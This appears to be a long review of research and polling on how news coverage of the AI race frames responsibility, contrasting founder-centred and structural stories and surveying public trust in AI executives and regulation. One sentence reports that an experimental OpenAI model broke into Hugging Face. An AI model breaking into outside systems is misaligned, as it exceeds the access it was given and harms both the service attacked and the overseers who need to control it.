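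*Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) found that people from business appeared as sources more than twice as often as scientists, who appeared in 29.1% of the articles studied. The study sampled 399 articles from nearly 2,500 that mentioned AI in five newspapers, choosing at random within each newspaper and year. More than half of the nearly 2,500 came from the New York Times. Three graduate students classified the sampled articles after practising on 40 of them, and their agreement averaged 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

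Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, counted the people mentioned in three months of the New York Times's AI coverage and found that only 3.5% came from civil society organisations. Barakat also noticed that the newspaper called people inside the industry "experts" but described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert", and that some articles cast Anthropic and OpenAI as hero and villain.

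| Coverage | What the researchers counted | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|
| Six British outlets, eight months | Different sources | 33% |
| Five American newspapers, 2009–2018 | Articles with at least one business source | 64.7% |
| New York Times, January–March 2024 | People quoted | 67% |

These figures measure different things, so the steep rise they appear to show may not be real. An article that quotes one engineer and three professors counts fully towards the second figure, but only one of the four people quoted would count towards the third. The three months Barakat studied were also unusual, because Musk sued OpenAI in February 2024 and Altman rejoined its board in March.

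None of the three studies separated chief executives from other employees, so heavy reliance on industry sources does not show a focus on founders. Chuan and colleagues came closest to measuring such a focus. They classed 61.2% of the articles as episodic, 26.8% as thematic and the rest as mixed, but the episodic articles included reports of product launches, which need not involve a founder. They also found that 25.3% of articles focused on individuals' opinions and experiences, compared with 48.1% that focused on consequences for society, and the individuals could be ordinary users. Articles about business were more likely than others to be both episodic and focused on individuals, which is consistent with business reporters writing about executives.

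More recent research gives a mixed picture. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, studied a quality newspaper and a tabloid in each of Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States. They found that both businesses and scientists had a strong voice, and that journalists supplied much of the context themselves. Their sample ends in mid-November 2022, about two weeks before ChatGPT came out, so it misses Altman's rise to fame.

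*Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) examined whom the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal held responsible in that period for creating and solving ethical problems with systems such as ChatGPT. The two newspapers attributed responsibility to society more often than to individuals. This counts against the view that the press blames everything on a few men, although "individuals" in such a study need not mean executives. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024* (2025), a Virginia Tech thesis, sorted 300 articles from three American newspapers into eight frames, including misinformation, regulation, jobs and the environment. A profile of Altman might fit several of these, so we cannot tell from the frames how many articles were about him.

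No study here directly measures how often AI news centres on a founder or explains a company's decision by its leader's character. Researchers have been quicker to study whether journalists write about the software as if it were a person. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* examined 18,032 articles for language that attributes a humanlike mind to AI, and found it present but not dominant. The belief that reporting centres on founders therefore rests on prominent books, profiles and trial coverage, and it may well be much less true of daily news than of those.

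A study of this question might take one decision, such as OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, collect every article about it, and record which cause each article gives. Counting names would be a poor method, because an article can name people without reporting what they say. Zai and colleagues compared their own reading with an automated method and found that the software overestimated politicians' part in the debate for this reason.

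### A contest of elites

Musk's trial against OpenAI drew the most detailed criticism of founder-centred coverage in 2026. That criticism appeared in *Corporate Media Covers AI as a Contest of Elites*, a Truthout article by Andy Lee Roth, an editor at Project Censored, which monitors the American press. Roth (2026) took examples from 104 articles in major American newspapers. Reporters called Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman "titans" and described their clothes. One expert compared the coming trial to "the landing of the Hindenburg on the deck of the Titanic". The New York Times said the case was worth following partly because it showed how two men worth more than $670 billion together behave under pressure.

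Roth complains that reporters kept saying the case would shape the future of AI but rarely asked whose future. They wrote little about how AI shifts power within society or how ordinary people might have a say in its use. He found a rare exception in a Times article, where Max Tegmark said that AI is "less regulated in America than sandwiches". Roth quotes the journalism professor Jay Rosen's advice to report "not the odds, but the stakes", and thinks that covering AI as a race turns most of the public into bystanders.

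His examples are telling, but he does not say how many of the 104 articles had these faults. Court reporters also have a partial defence, because they have to describe the trial that takes place, and on the first day Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told Musk's lawyers that it was not a trial about the safety risks of AI. Editors have less of an excuse, since they could have run other articles beside the daily reports. Some journalists seem to have had doubts too. In PBS's *What did we learn from the Elon Musk Sam Altman trial*, the Times reporter Mike Isaac was asked why the case mattered to people outside the industry, and he said that many journalists had been asking much the same thing. Wachspress (2026) reports in *More and more, and everyone loses* that there were more cameras than protesters outside the courthouse on the fifth day.

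Roth objects to any story told as a contest between elites, including a race between companies or countries. Many structural accounts take that form, so his argument does not simply favour them. The game-theory models of an AI race include only the competitors. An article about Microsoft's rivalry with Google could leave out the public as completely as one about Musk's rivalry with Altman.

Episodic reporting can also focus on individuals who are not founders. Oakland Review of Books' *The billionaires’ duel at the courthouse* (2026) describes the prospective jurors, whom the court would pay roughly $8 an hour. One worked sixteen-hour days for the prison service. Another would lose laboratory wages and had a second job walking dogs.

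### Whom the attention suits

In *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, published in The New Republic, Kate Aronoff (2026) argues that technology executives benefit when people discuss their opinions and moral character instead of regulating their companies. Aronoff was responding to a Politico interview in which Altman said the world should accept "some bad things happening" in exchange for AI's benefits. The magazine also ran the article as *Why Are We Paying So Much Attention to Sam Altman?* Both headlines name him, which suggests that editors find it hard to leave him out even when they want readers to look elsewhere.

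The attention is useful to executives, but that does not mean they planned it. OpenAI can hardly have wanted a portrait of Altman as a habitual liar before a share sale. Such a portrait might still suit the rest of the industry, because readers who conclude that the problem is Altman may think it would be solved if someone like Amodei won.

But discussion of a person and discussion of regulation do not always compete. Altman was in the news all spring, first because of the New Yorker's investigation and then because of the trial. In July OpenAI disclosed that one of its experimental models had broken into Hugging Face, an open-source AI database, and lawmakers from both parties called for investigations and legal action, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Lawmakers were evidently still paying attention to the company after months of coverage of Altman. They might have acted sooner without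 that coverage, but nobody has shown this.

The New Republic's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman Are on the Same Side*, published after the verdict, reports that local opposition blocked or stalled nearly 50 data centre projects worth at least $156 billion in 2025, and cites Hao's view that feuds among the elite draw attention away from such fights. Those projects matter to the race because the chips need data centres to house them. The article is less convincing when it treats the founders' feuds as minor, because the feuds may have added competitors.

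### Access and accountability

Much of this criticism conflates writing too much about executives with being too easy on them. Dean Starkman separated the two in *The Watchdog That Didn't Bark* (2014), his study of the American business press before the 2008 financial crisis. Access reporting gets information from powerful people, while accountability reporting gets information about them, often from people with less power. Starkman thought that business reporters relied too heavily on access and so failed to warn the public about mortgage lenders.

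Both access and accountability reporting can concentrate on a person. The Stratechery interview is access reporting about Altman, while Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's New Yorker investigation is mainly accountability reporting about him, even though Altman spoke to them many times. Structural reporting can be deferential too. A journalist who repeats a company's forecast of its own spending, or its claim that competition leaves it no choice, is doing access reporting even without profiling anyone. The podcast Tech Won't Save Us discussed the New Yorker article as part of a wider failure in which reporters repeatedly give chief executives the benefit of the doubt and then find out that they were misled. More investigations of executives would help to address this credulity.

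Starkman's model of accountability reporting was Ida Tarbell, whose history of Standard Oil appeared in McClure's Magazine from 1902. Tarbell combined structural reporting with reporting on individuals. She explained how secret deals with railways helped the company crush its competitors, but she also interviewed one of its senior executives at length and later wrote a harsh character study of its founder, John D. Rockefeller.

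Investigations of individuals have also supplied much of the evidence that structural critics need. Farrow and Marantz were looking into Altman's honesty when they learned of the safety team's missing compute and Microsoft's veto over mergers, which are facts about resources and contracts. Truthout, which published Roth's criticism in June, relied on executives' own words in September, when Walker (2026) reported in *Court Filing Shows OpenAI Execs Hoped to Make “Gazillions”* that they worried millions of people could see their product as "theft of unprecedented proportions". Critics can infer from a business model that a company takes other people's work, but they needed the executives' words to show that the executives had foreseen the accusation, which bears directly on blame.

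Scholars who study power also focus on individuals. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of the AI industry's ideology, identified nineteen executives and investors whose writings deserved attention because they control money and development. Personal history can even test a theory about corporate interests, using evidence that financial records don't contain. Some cynics believe that AI companies warn of extinction to promote their products or to distract people from nearer harms. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies.

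More reporting on Sam Altman brings diminishing returns. In *Sam Altman profile misses the mark*, the blogger manton (2026) thought the New Yorker's reporters had used their talents on "personality quirks and office drama" when they could have investigated AI's effects on the economy. Mowshowitz liked the article better but found only a handful of important new details about the board crisis in its 18,000 words. Its most valuable findings for explaining the AI race were about other matters.

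Journalists have reason to scrutinise powerful people whether or not those people caused the race. Someone who can stop a dangerous project should have to explain why he hasn't, even if any likely replacement would also have let it continue. By that standard, the best subjects are those with the most freedom to act differently, and journalists should focus less on Altman's ping-pong and more on what Page and Brin have told Google's managers to do. Page's silence is an obstacle for access reporters but should matter less to accountability reporters, who can work from documents and interviews with former employees.

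## Does the framing of a story change whom people blame?

Journalists' focus on founders affects public judgment only if readers would have judged differently after another kind of story. Experiments since the 1980s suggest that they often would, though the difference is usually small. The best-known experiments are about poverty, crime, pensions and food poisoning, so applying them to the AI race takes some care.

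### Iyengar's television experiments

The political scientist Shanto Iyengar introduced the distinction between episodic and thematic frames. Nisbet, a communication scholar, gives the example of an episodic report on poverty that shows a single mother in Chicago struggling to heat her home in winter. A thematic report might explain how wages and public assistance have changed across the country.

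Iyengar showed people television news and varied part of it. According to an anonymous 2008 summary of *Television News and Citizens' Explanations of National Affairs* (1987), viewers in the paper's experiments watched seven stories, one of which differed between groups, and then answered open-ended questions. They had to come up with their own explanations, with no list of answers to suggest any. For *How Citizens Think about National Issues* (1989), people from Suffolk County, New York, completed questionnaires before and after watching videotapes about poverty, racial inequality, crime and terrorism.

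Iyengar distinguished responsibility for causing a problem from responsibility for solving it, which he called "treatment responsibility". Neither is quite the same as blame, but viewers who say that poor people cause their own poverty are usually criticizing them too. Iyengar's results therefore can't show whether a story changed viewers' beliefs about causes, their moral judgments or both.

Viewers tended to hold society responsible for poverty when the news presented it as a general condition, and to hold the poor person responsible when it presented one individual. Nisbet reports that white middle-class viewers held poor people more responsible after stories about black poverty, especially episodic stories about black mothers. Wendy Gross (2007) writes in *The Interaction of Priming and Framing in the Mass Media* that Iyengar also found people put more blame on poor people who were single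 mothers, nonwhite or well educated. Prejudice may explain some of this, but people presumably blamed the well educated more because they thought education gave them more ways to escape poverty.

The political effects differed by issue. In *Is Anyone Responsible?*, Iyengar (1991) combined his work on crime, terrorism, poverty, unemployment, racial inequality and the Iran-Contra affair, a scandal over the Reagan administration's secret arms sales. Prinz reports in a 1992 review, also titled *Is Anyone Responsible?*, that episodic coverage of poverty reduced support for government programmes. Episodic coverage of crime and terrorism increased support for the death penalty and military intervention.

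Iyengar (1996), in *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues*, concluded that television's reliance on episodic stories hides the connection between national problems and what political leaders do about them. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than its fame suggests. Shah, Kwak and colleagues (2004), in *The Interplay of News Frames on Cognitive Complexity*, point out that many of Iyengar's results were in the direction he predicted but not statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced them.

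Shah and colleagues suggest that the results were inconsistent because Iyengar's two frames differ in two ways. Episodic stories focus on a particular event rather than a lasting problem, and on individuals rather than society. A story about AI can have one of these features without the other. Hagey's biography of Altman is about an individual but covers decades, whereas a report on the week the American government restricted chip supplies covers a single event but gives a structural explanation. Founder-centred and structural accounts differ mainly in whether they focus on individuals or their circumstances, so experiments that also vary the time span are an imperfect guide to how these accounts affect blame.

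In their own experiment, Shah and colleagues telephoned 379 people in and around Madison, Wisconsin, in 1999 and played each of them one of six versions of a radio report about urban growth. The versions described either gains or losses for individuals, the community or both. Listeners then explained the issue as if to a friend. Those who heard about gains to the community gave the most detailed explanations. The researchers measured how complex people's thoughts were, not whom they blamed. Still, a structural story about what everyone could gain by slowing down together might make readers think harder about the AI race than one about what everyone could lose.

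### How individual stories persuade

Iyengar thought that episodic stories changed political opinions by making viewers hold individuals responsible. Springer and Harwood (2014) tested this explanation in *The Influence of Episodic and Thematic Frames on Policy and Group Attitudes*. They gave 197 American students, whose average age was about 21, one of four articles. Three argued for abolishing Social Security, the American public pension. The first featured a wealthy chief executive retiring by choice at 73, the second featured a man of 65 forced to retire by memory problems, and the third relied on statistics. The fourth article, used for comparison, was about personality genes in bees. The students then rated, on scales from 1 to 5, how responsible older people are for financing their own retirement and how much they themselves supported Social Security.

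| Article | Older people's own responsibility | Support for Social Security |
|---|---|---|
| Wealthy chief executive | 4.12 | 3.58 |
| Man with memory problems | 3.87 | 3.48 |
| Statistics | 3.62 | 3.81 |
| Bees | 3.96 | 3.74 |

Both individual stories reduced support for the pension compared with the statistics. For the chief executive's story, Springer and Harwood attribute about 24% of the effect to a stronger belief in individual responsibility and about 19% to a weaker belief in the government's responsibility, which leaves more than half unexplained. They did not find that these beliefs explained the effect of the story about the man with memory problems, which reduced support at least as much. Iyengar's explanation therefore seems correct for some individual stories, but it accounts for only part of their effect. Readers may also pay closer attention to a story about a person, or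 argue with it less.

Compared with students who read the baseline article about bees, those who read the statistics rated individual responsibility 0.34 points lower, and those who read about the chief executive rated it 0.16 points higher. Neither difference is statistically reliable. If the pattern held for AI, structural stories would reduce blame of founders more than founder-centred stories would increase it.

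Stories about individuals are not always more persuasive. Kimberly Gross's *Framing Persuasive Appeals* (2008) tested arguments against mandatory minimum prison sentences. A version about one prisoner aroused more emotion, but a thematic version was more persuasive overall. This result may differ from the pension study's because the two arguments rely on different claims. The case for abolishing Social Security depends on individuals being able to look after themselves, and a story about a rich, capable man supports that idea. Opponents of mandatory sentences need to show a fault in the law, and a story about one offender may draw attention to what the offender did.

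If that is right, a profile of a dishonest founder is a good way to argue for dismissing him but a poor way to argue for regulating his industry. Farrow had the whole industry in mind when he investigated Altman, but some readers may have concluded only that OpenAI needs a new chief executive. A writer can reduce this risk by combining the two kinds of story. Springer and Harwood discuss an experiment about obesity in which the most effective message overall included both a personal story and background information. Hao attempts this combination in *Empire of AI*.

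A story's effect also depends on the reader's values. Nisbet describes an experiment by Shen and Edwards in which students read one of two articles about welfare reform. One stressed that recipients should work, and the other that restrictions would hurt children. Among students who read the article about work, those who strongly valued individualism raised more objections to welfare than the others did. The researchers found no similar effect among strongly humanitarian students who read the article about children. A hostile profile of Musk might likewise most affect people who believe that individuals are responsible for their own success or failure, including some who would otherwise admire him.

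In *Real, but Limited*, Amsalem and Zoizner combined the results of more than a hundred political experiments and found that framing had moderate effects on attitudes but very little effect on behaviour. Someone who blames Altman slightly more after reading an article might not vote differently or stop using ChatGPT.

### The company or its people

A reader who changes their mind after reading a different story isn't necessarily irrational. Druckman's *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (2001) distinguishes effects of wording from effects of emphasis. In an experiment on wording, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When they described the first programme as certain to save 200 people, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. When they described the same outcome to another group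 as 400 deaths, 78% preferred the gamble.

Founder-centred and structural stories differ in emphasis and usually in content. One reader may learn that Altman denied the existence of a clause in Microsoft's contract, and another that OpenAI could not afford its computers without Microsoft. Because they have learned different facts, they are unlikely to reach exactly the same conclusion about whom to blame. That difference would be compatible with Druckman's view that people mostly use frames competently.

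In *The Morality of Organization vs. Organized Members*, Tang, Koval and colleagues came closer to changing only the wording. In seven experiments, they described a small organization either as an organization made up of people or as people who made up an organization. For example, some participants read about "Keller's Market", a catering company owned by Pauline, Trevor and Jan, while others read about Pauline, Trevor and Jan, who owned a catering company called Keller's Market. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how responsible the company or its members were for something that had gone wrong.

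| What went wrong | Described as an organization | Described as its members |
|---|---|---|
| Caterers used processed ingredients | 6.14 | 5.65 |
| A delivery business charged for services nobody had ordered | 6.08 | 4.59 |
| Caterers' food made people ill | 5.17 | 4.83 |
| The same, after they deliberately skipped a check to save money | 5.21 | 5.31 |
| A farm's chicken caused an outbreak of salmonella | 6.11 | 5.58 |
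| A restaurant or charity did not fully inspect its food | 5.86 | 5.61 |
| A caterer's cold store failed | 5.81 | 5.15 |
| The same, after the caterer cut costs | 6.04 | 5.76 |

In every case but one, participants held the organization more responsible than its members. Tang and colleagues attribute this mainly to perceived control. People seem to think that an organization can direct events, whereas its members may not know what their colleagues are doing. The difference between the two descriptions was not statistically significant in the exception, where participants had read that the caterers had complete control over the quality of the food and had deliberately not asked a supplier for certification.

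In Tang's salmonella experiment, framing made about half as much difference to people who believed strongly in free will as to people who did not, though the evidence for this was marginal. Believers in free will were presumably ready to hold the members responsible anyway, so the wording affected their judgement less. In the welfare experiment, by contrast, individualists responded more strongly to the story that matched their values.

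Reading about the organization rather than its members also made participants more willing to punish it. When the caterer had cut costs, they rated the fine it deserved at 5.11 out of 7, compared with 4.72 for participants who had read about its members. In an earlier experiment that used restaurant grades as the punishment, the two descriptions led to almost identical grades. Wording that changes how responsible people think someone is may therefore not change what they want done about it.

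Tang and colleagues suggest that a company could soften criticism by presenting itself as a group of people. For example, OpenAI might face milder criticism if it wrote "the people who make up OpenAI have delayed their safety report" instead of "OpenAI has delayed its safety report." A profile of Altman is different because it focuses on the person with the most control and often describes him using it. The experiments listed owners or workers side by side and did not compare an organization with its chief executive. But Tang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were angrier at an organization than at its chief executive over the same wrongdoing, so even a damning story about Altman might provoke less anger than the same story about OpenAI.

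### Extreme results

Readers may think of a leader even when a story does not mention one. In *The Romance of Leadership* (1985), the management scholars Meindl, Ehrlich and Dukerich argued that people exaggerate the influence of leaders because leadership offers a simple explanation for complicated events. In their experiments, participants saw the leader as a more important cause of a company's performance when results were extremely good or extremely bad than when they were moderate.

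The romance of leadership suggests that people will credit Amodei and Altman for the extremely fast growth of Anthropic and OpenAI, even if they read mainly about chips and customer demand. It also suggests that after an AI disaster people would look for a founder to blame, and would look harder the worse the disaster was. But a disaster's size is poor evidence of who caused it. In the simplest version of the 2013 model of an AI race, all teams choose the same level of care, and whether the winner's AI works safely depends on luck.

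The 1985 experiments were mainly about explanation, so they support a prediction about causal responsibility better than one about blame. People might think a founder caused a disaster without thinking he acted wrongly, for example if nobody could have known about the danger. In practice, they may not separate causing harm from acting wrongly, especially when they are angry.

### Three versions of one story

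A newspaper could reasonably use any of three headlines for a story about OpenAI's safety team not getting the compute it was promised: "Altman's broken promise to safety researchers", "OpenAI broke its promise to safety researchers" or "Race for customers leaves safety research short of chips".

Iyengar's work predicts that readers of the first version will blame Altman and want a different leader, while readers of the third will blame the market and want regulation. Tang's experiments predict that readers of the second version will judge OpenAI more harshly than they would if the headline named the researchers, managers and directors who make up the company. The romance of leadership predicts that if neglecting the research later contributed to a catastrophe, many readers of each version would blame Altman.

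Iyengar and Tang seem to disagree about whether naming people makes audiences hold them more or less responsible, partly because they made different comparisons. Iyengar's viewers could attribute a problem to individuals or to society, whereas Tang's participants rated one small organization under two descriptions. A story about Altman could therefore lead readers to blame him more relative to the market, yet leave them less angry overall than a story about OpenAI as a company.

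Perceived control may explain the rest. People blamed the educated poor more than the uneducated poor, and they blamed caterers as much as a catering company once they knew the caterers had chosen to skip a check. So whether a story describes Altman as having a choice may matter more than whether it names him. A sympathetic profile that shows him giving in to investors could reduce blame, while a dry analysis of contracts could increase it by showing that he had enough money to wait. This would also explain why executives so often say that competition leaves them no choice. If readers believe that claim, it should protect an executive from blame in any kind of story.

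The three headlines would also test Shah's point about time. A newspaper could tell the first story as one broken promise or as the latest in a series going back to Altman's first company. The second version still focuses on an individual, but it gives readers more reason to think he would behave the same way again. It might therefore produce more blame than a report of a single event. A simple contrast between episodic and thematic frames would not predict that result.

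### Founders and the poor

Iyengar's best-known results are about people with little power. Viewers who blame a poor woman for her poverty excuse the officials and employers who might have helped her. AI founders such as Musk and Altman have a great deal of power, so readers who blame them are accusing people who could have acted differently on a large scale. A thematic story might help a campaign against poverty, but critics who want to hold powerful people to account can't assume it will help them.

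FrameWorks Institute's *Episodic vs. Thematic Stories* (2017) recommends thematic stories to build support for policy, because people who read about individuals are less likely to hold government and other institutions responsible for solving a problem. This could still be true of AI, where someone preoccupied with Altman's honesty may ask less of Congress. But the institute's own examples show how hard it is to compare the two kinds of story fairly. Its episodic story about childhood obesity concerns an eight-year-old English boy who weighed 218 pounds, while its thematic one reports that American schools are serving healthier food. The first is alarming and the second encouraging, so any difference in readers' reactions could come from tone rather than framing.

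Stories about AI founders resemble stories about crime and terrorism more than stories about poverty, because the person in them has allegedly caused harm rather than suffered it. If readers treat founders as Iyengar's viewers treated criminals, they may favour punishing particular people, perhaps by prosecuting or dismissing them, which could remove a reckless executive without slowing the AI race.

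Founders are also famous. Iyengar's viewers had probably never heard of the poor people in his news stories, but many readers have held opinions about Musk for years, and one article is unlikely to change those opinions much. People have read hundreds of articles about him, though, and experiments that measure opinions just after one story cannot detect the effect of that long exposure. They may underestimate it if the effects accumulate, or overestimate it if people soon forget what they read or come across competing stories.

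Company size is another difficulty, because Tang's invented businesses had only a few members, whereas a frontier AI company has thousands of employees. The researchers thought the effect could go either way in a very large organization. People might doubt that so many members could coordinate, and so hold them less responsible than the company. Or they might expect a company with such resources to have everything under control, however a writer describes it.

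Neither Iyengar nor Tang tested stories about AI companies. A direct test would randomly assign people to read founder-centred, company-centred or structural reports of the same decision, with a fourth group reading about something unrelated. It could use an invented company first, to avoid existing opinions of Altman and Musk, and then a real one. The researchers would need to ask separately whether another leader would have made the same decision, whether this leader acted wrongly and what should happen next. They should also tell half the readers that the leader could have waited six months without losing his job. If that removed the difference between the versions, the likely explanation would be how much control readers thought the leader had. If founder-centred stories made readers condemn the leader more but left them just as sure that anyone else would have done the same, the framing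 would have changed how much they blamed him but not what they thought caused the decision.

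## Whom does the public hold responsible for dangerous AI development?

Polls in 2025 and 2026 repeatedly found that most Americans distrust the people who run AI companies, and that most want the government to regulate AI more. Pollsters seldom asked who is to blame for dangerous haste, so commentators tend to infer the answer from questions about other things. American views are also unusual. In *The AI Trust Report* for the polling company Morning Consult, Laughlin (2026) found that people in India, Brazil and Nigeria trust ChatGPT far more than Americans do.

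### Dislike, trust and blame

Someone can dislike Musk for his politics and still expect him to handle AI sensibly, or enjoy Altman's interviews without trusting him with AI. Blame goes further than distrust because it requires believing that someone has already done wrong.

Altman is less famous than the coverage of him suggests. On 21–23 April 2026, about two weeks after the New Yorker published its investigation, the polling company Verasight asked 2,000 American adults how favorably they viewed several technology executives. Nearly a third did not know who Altman was (Verasight, *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is*, 2026). Almost everyone knew who Musk was (Verasight, *Americans have a negative view of Elon Musk*, 2026).

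In August, CNBC and Generation Lab asked people aged 18 to 34 about nine executives. *AI has failed to win people's trust* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the sample size as 1,088, and *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports the question as "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?"

| | Altman | Musk |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable opinion, all adults, April | 18% | 34% |
| Unfavourable opinion | 28% | 47% |
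| Neither | 24% | 16% |
| Did not know him | 31% | 2% |
| Trusted on AI, ages 18–34, August | 31% | 30% |
| Not trusted on AI | 69% | 70% |

Musk appears much more disliked than Altman mainly because more people have an opinion of him. In April, 39% of people with an opinion of Altman viewed him favourably, compared with 42% for Musk. The August answers add up to 100% for each man, so young people who had never heard of an executive were probably counted as distrusting him. That may be why TechSpot reports that only 24% trusted Dario Amodei. Laughlin reports that in March and April, 73% of American adults had no opinion on whether to trust Anthropic, and 80% had none on Musk's company, xAI. Nearly all of them know of Musk, so his popularity is a poor guide to what they think of xAI.

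Morning Consult came closest to asking about blame. On 6 May 2026 it asked 1,048 adults which statements from a list about American AI companies they agreed with. 28% agreed that the companies "are run by people who are not trustworthy". Slightly more agreed that they put profit before the public good (31%), generally move too fast (31%) or have too much influence (30%). Complaints about character were about as common as complaints about money and power, and the same people may have made both. The complaint about profit could refer either to greedy executives or to companies that have to satisfy investors.

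Only 12% agreed that the leaders are "generally credible and trustworthy", but the other 88% don't necessarily think them dishonest, since many people presumably skipped statements on which they had no view. A plainer question produced a less extreme result. *Key finding* (Ludwig, 2026), published by the Pew Research Center, reports that 33% of American adults in November 2026 had confidence in technology leaders to act in the public's best interests, a lower share than for any other group in the survey. But this question also measures what people expect of executives, and someone could expect them to act badly without blaming them for the AI race.

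### New leaders, new rules or both

None of these polls asked whether Altman or anyone else should lose his job. The CNBC poll gives indirect evidence, because at least 65% of young people distrusted every executive on its list. Someone who distrusts all nine is unlikely to feel much safer if one of them replaces another.

Pollsters have asked far more about regulating AI than about who is responsible for dangerous development. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 adults whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Sixty-five percent said too little, including 53% of Republicans, and only 8% said too much. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly. About eight in ten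 said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government.

Most poll respondents support AI rules even when the question mentions a drawback. Public Citizen (2026), a group that campaigns for regulation, cites a 2025 Gallup survey in which 80% wanted the government to maintain safety rules even if AI developed more slowly. In a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters on 15–18 May 2026, 80% put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation.

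Distrust of executives explains only part of the public's desire for AI regulation. In the Annenberg survey, 83% of those who expected AI's effects to be very negative said the government had done too little, but so did 43% of those who expected them to be very positive. The second group had only 84 people, so its figure is rough. Still, many people who like the technology seem to want rules for it.

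Many of the same people have little faith in those who would write the rules. Laughlin reports net trust to use AI responsibly, the share of adults who trust an institution minus the share who distrust it, as −14 for AI companies and −28 for the federal government. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that the president's policy was to let the companies "do whatever they want" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). She was criticizing the government for what the companies do, which a poll about executives would not capture.

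This lack of faith may explain a puzzling result from December 2025. Balara (2025) reports in *Fox News Poll* that 28% of 1,001 voters thought the technology industry should oversee AI, compared with 26% for state governments, 24% for Congress and 11% for the president. In a May 2026 poll, voters could assign responsibility to several groups. Fox News (2026) found that 54% wanted the industry to have "a great deal" of it, 51% said the same of the federal government and 39% of the states. The gap between the industry and the federal government is within the margin of error. The two polls also can't show whether voters changed their minds, because only the first made them choose one overseer.

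"Responsibility" in the May question means a job that somebody ought to do, which Iyengar called treatment responsibility. A voter might give the industry that job because it understands the technology, without blaming anyone. Another might blame the companies for the danger and therefore want somebody else to control them.

Support is also weaker for internationally coordinated rules, the kind that a race between countries would require. In the same May poll, 51% wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while six in ten Republicans opposed it.

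### Before and after the article and the trial

Little evidence suggests that the New Yorker investigation or Musk's suit against Altman moved opinion much. Verasight's April survey came after the article, so by itself it can't show whether Altman's reputation fell. Among young people, he was still the second most trusted of the nine executives in August, three months after the trial.

Opinion of AI as a whole had begun to sour earlier. Morning Consult's average net trust in ten AI brands peaked at 12.1 in October 2025 and had dropped to 8.5 by April 2026. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on 30 March that views of AI were worsening. As early as April 2025, 69% of Americans told Quinnipiac University (2025) that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Some opinion later recovered. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but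 Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found 46% favourable to AI and 45% unfavourable in early October, compared with 42% and 51% a month before.

Musk's popularity was also declining before the trial. In two surveys by Pew Research Center (2026), his favourable rating fell from 42% in early 2025 to 38% in January 2026. Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026) put him at 42% favourable and 48% unfavourable in mid-June, a month after the verdict, against 47% and 45% a year earlier. Anything that happened during that year could account for the drop. Comparing results from different pollsters would be even less reliable. Silver Bulletin's *How popular is Elon Musk?* (2026) noted two successive polls that put his net rating at −6 and −27, a gap far larger than one would expect a trial to cause.

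Party politics may matter more than either event. OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to Axios (2026). Altman's honesty is not obviously a partisan issue, but President Trump has opposed slowing AI down, and Democrats may now associate the industry with him. Readership of the New Yorker may be higher among Democrats, but it can't be the main reason, because Morning Consult's figures show that their trust had been sliding since October.

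### The firebomb and its explanations

Early on 10 April 2026, a few days after the New Yorker article appeared, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt, and police soon arrested a 20-year-old who was threatening to burn down OpenAI's headquarters (Dockery and Camino Gonzalez (2026), in *Molotov cocktail thrown at Sam Altman's home, man arrested*). A federal complaint alleges he meant to kill Altman. It also says he was carrying a document that set out his opposition to AI and named other AI executives, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After attacks on Sam Altman’s home, experts see parallels*.

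Altman published a blog post that afternoon, which TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quotes. He wrote that someone had warned him an "incendiary" article, published at a time of great anxiety about AI, had made things more dangerous for him. He had dismissed the warning, but now thought he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives". He later withdrew the word "incendiary", blaming a tough day.

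In the same post, Altman accepted some of the blame for OpenAI's troubles. He admitted that he avoided conflict and had handled the old board badly, and called himself "a flawed person in the center of an exceptionally complex situation". But he attributed much of the industry's infighting to the lure of AGI. He compared it to the ring of power in Tolkien's novels, which corrupts those who want it, and concluded that nobody should have the ring.

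Others blamed people who warn that AI could cause human extinction. Chris Lehane, by then OpenAI's head of global policy, said the thoughts that "Doomers" had put out have consequences. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the attack the logical outcome of the message in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

In *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (2026), the journalist Robert Wright argued that wealthy people had kept serious discussion of regulation from getting anywhere, and that this drives some worried people to fury. He quoted another journalist, Casey Newton, who had called AI "a top-down moment" on the podcast Hard Fork. Newton said that a small group with access to huge amounts of capital was building AI quickly, and that ordinary people felt they had not asked for it and had no control over it.

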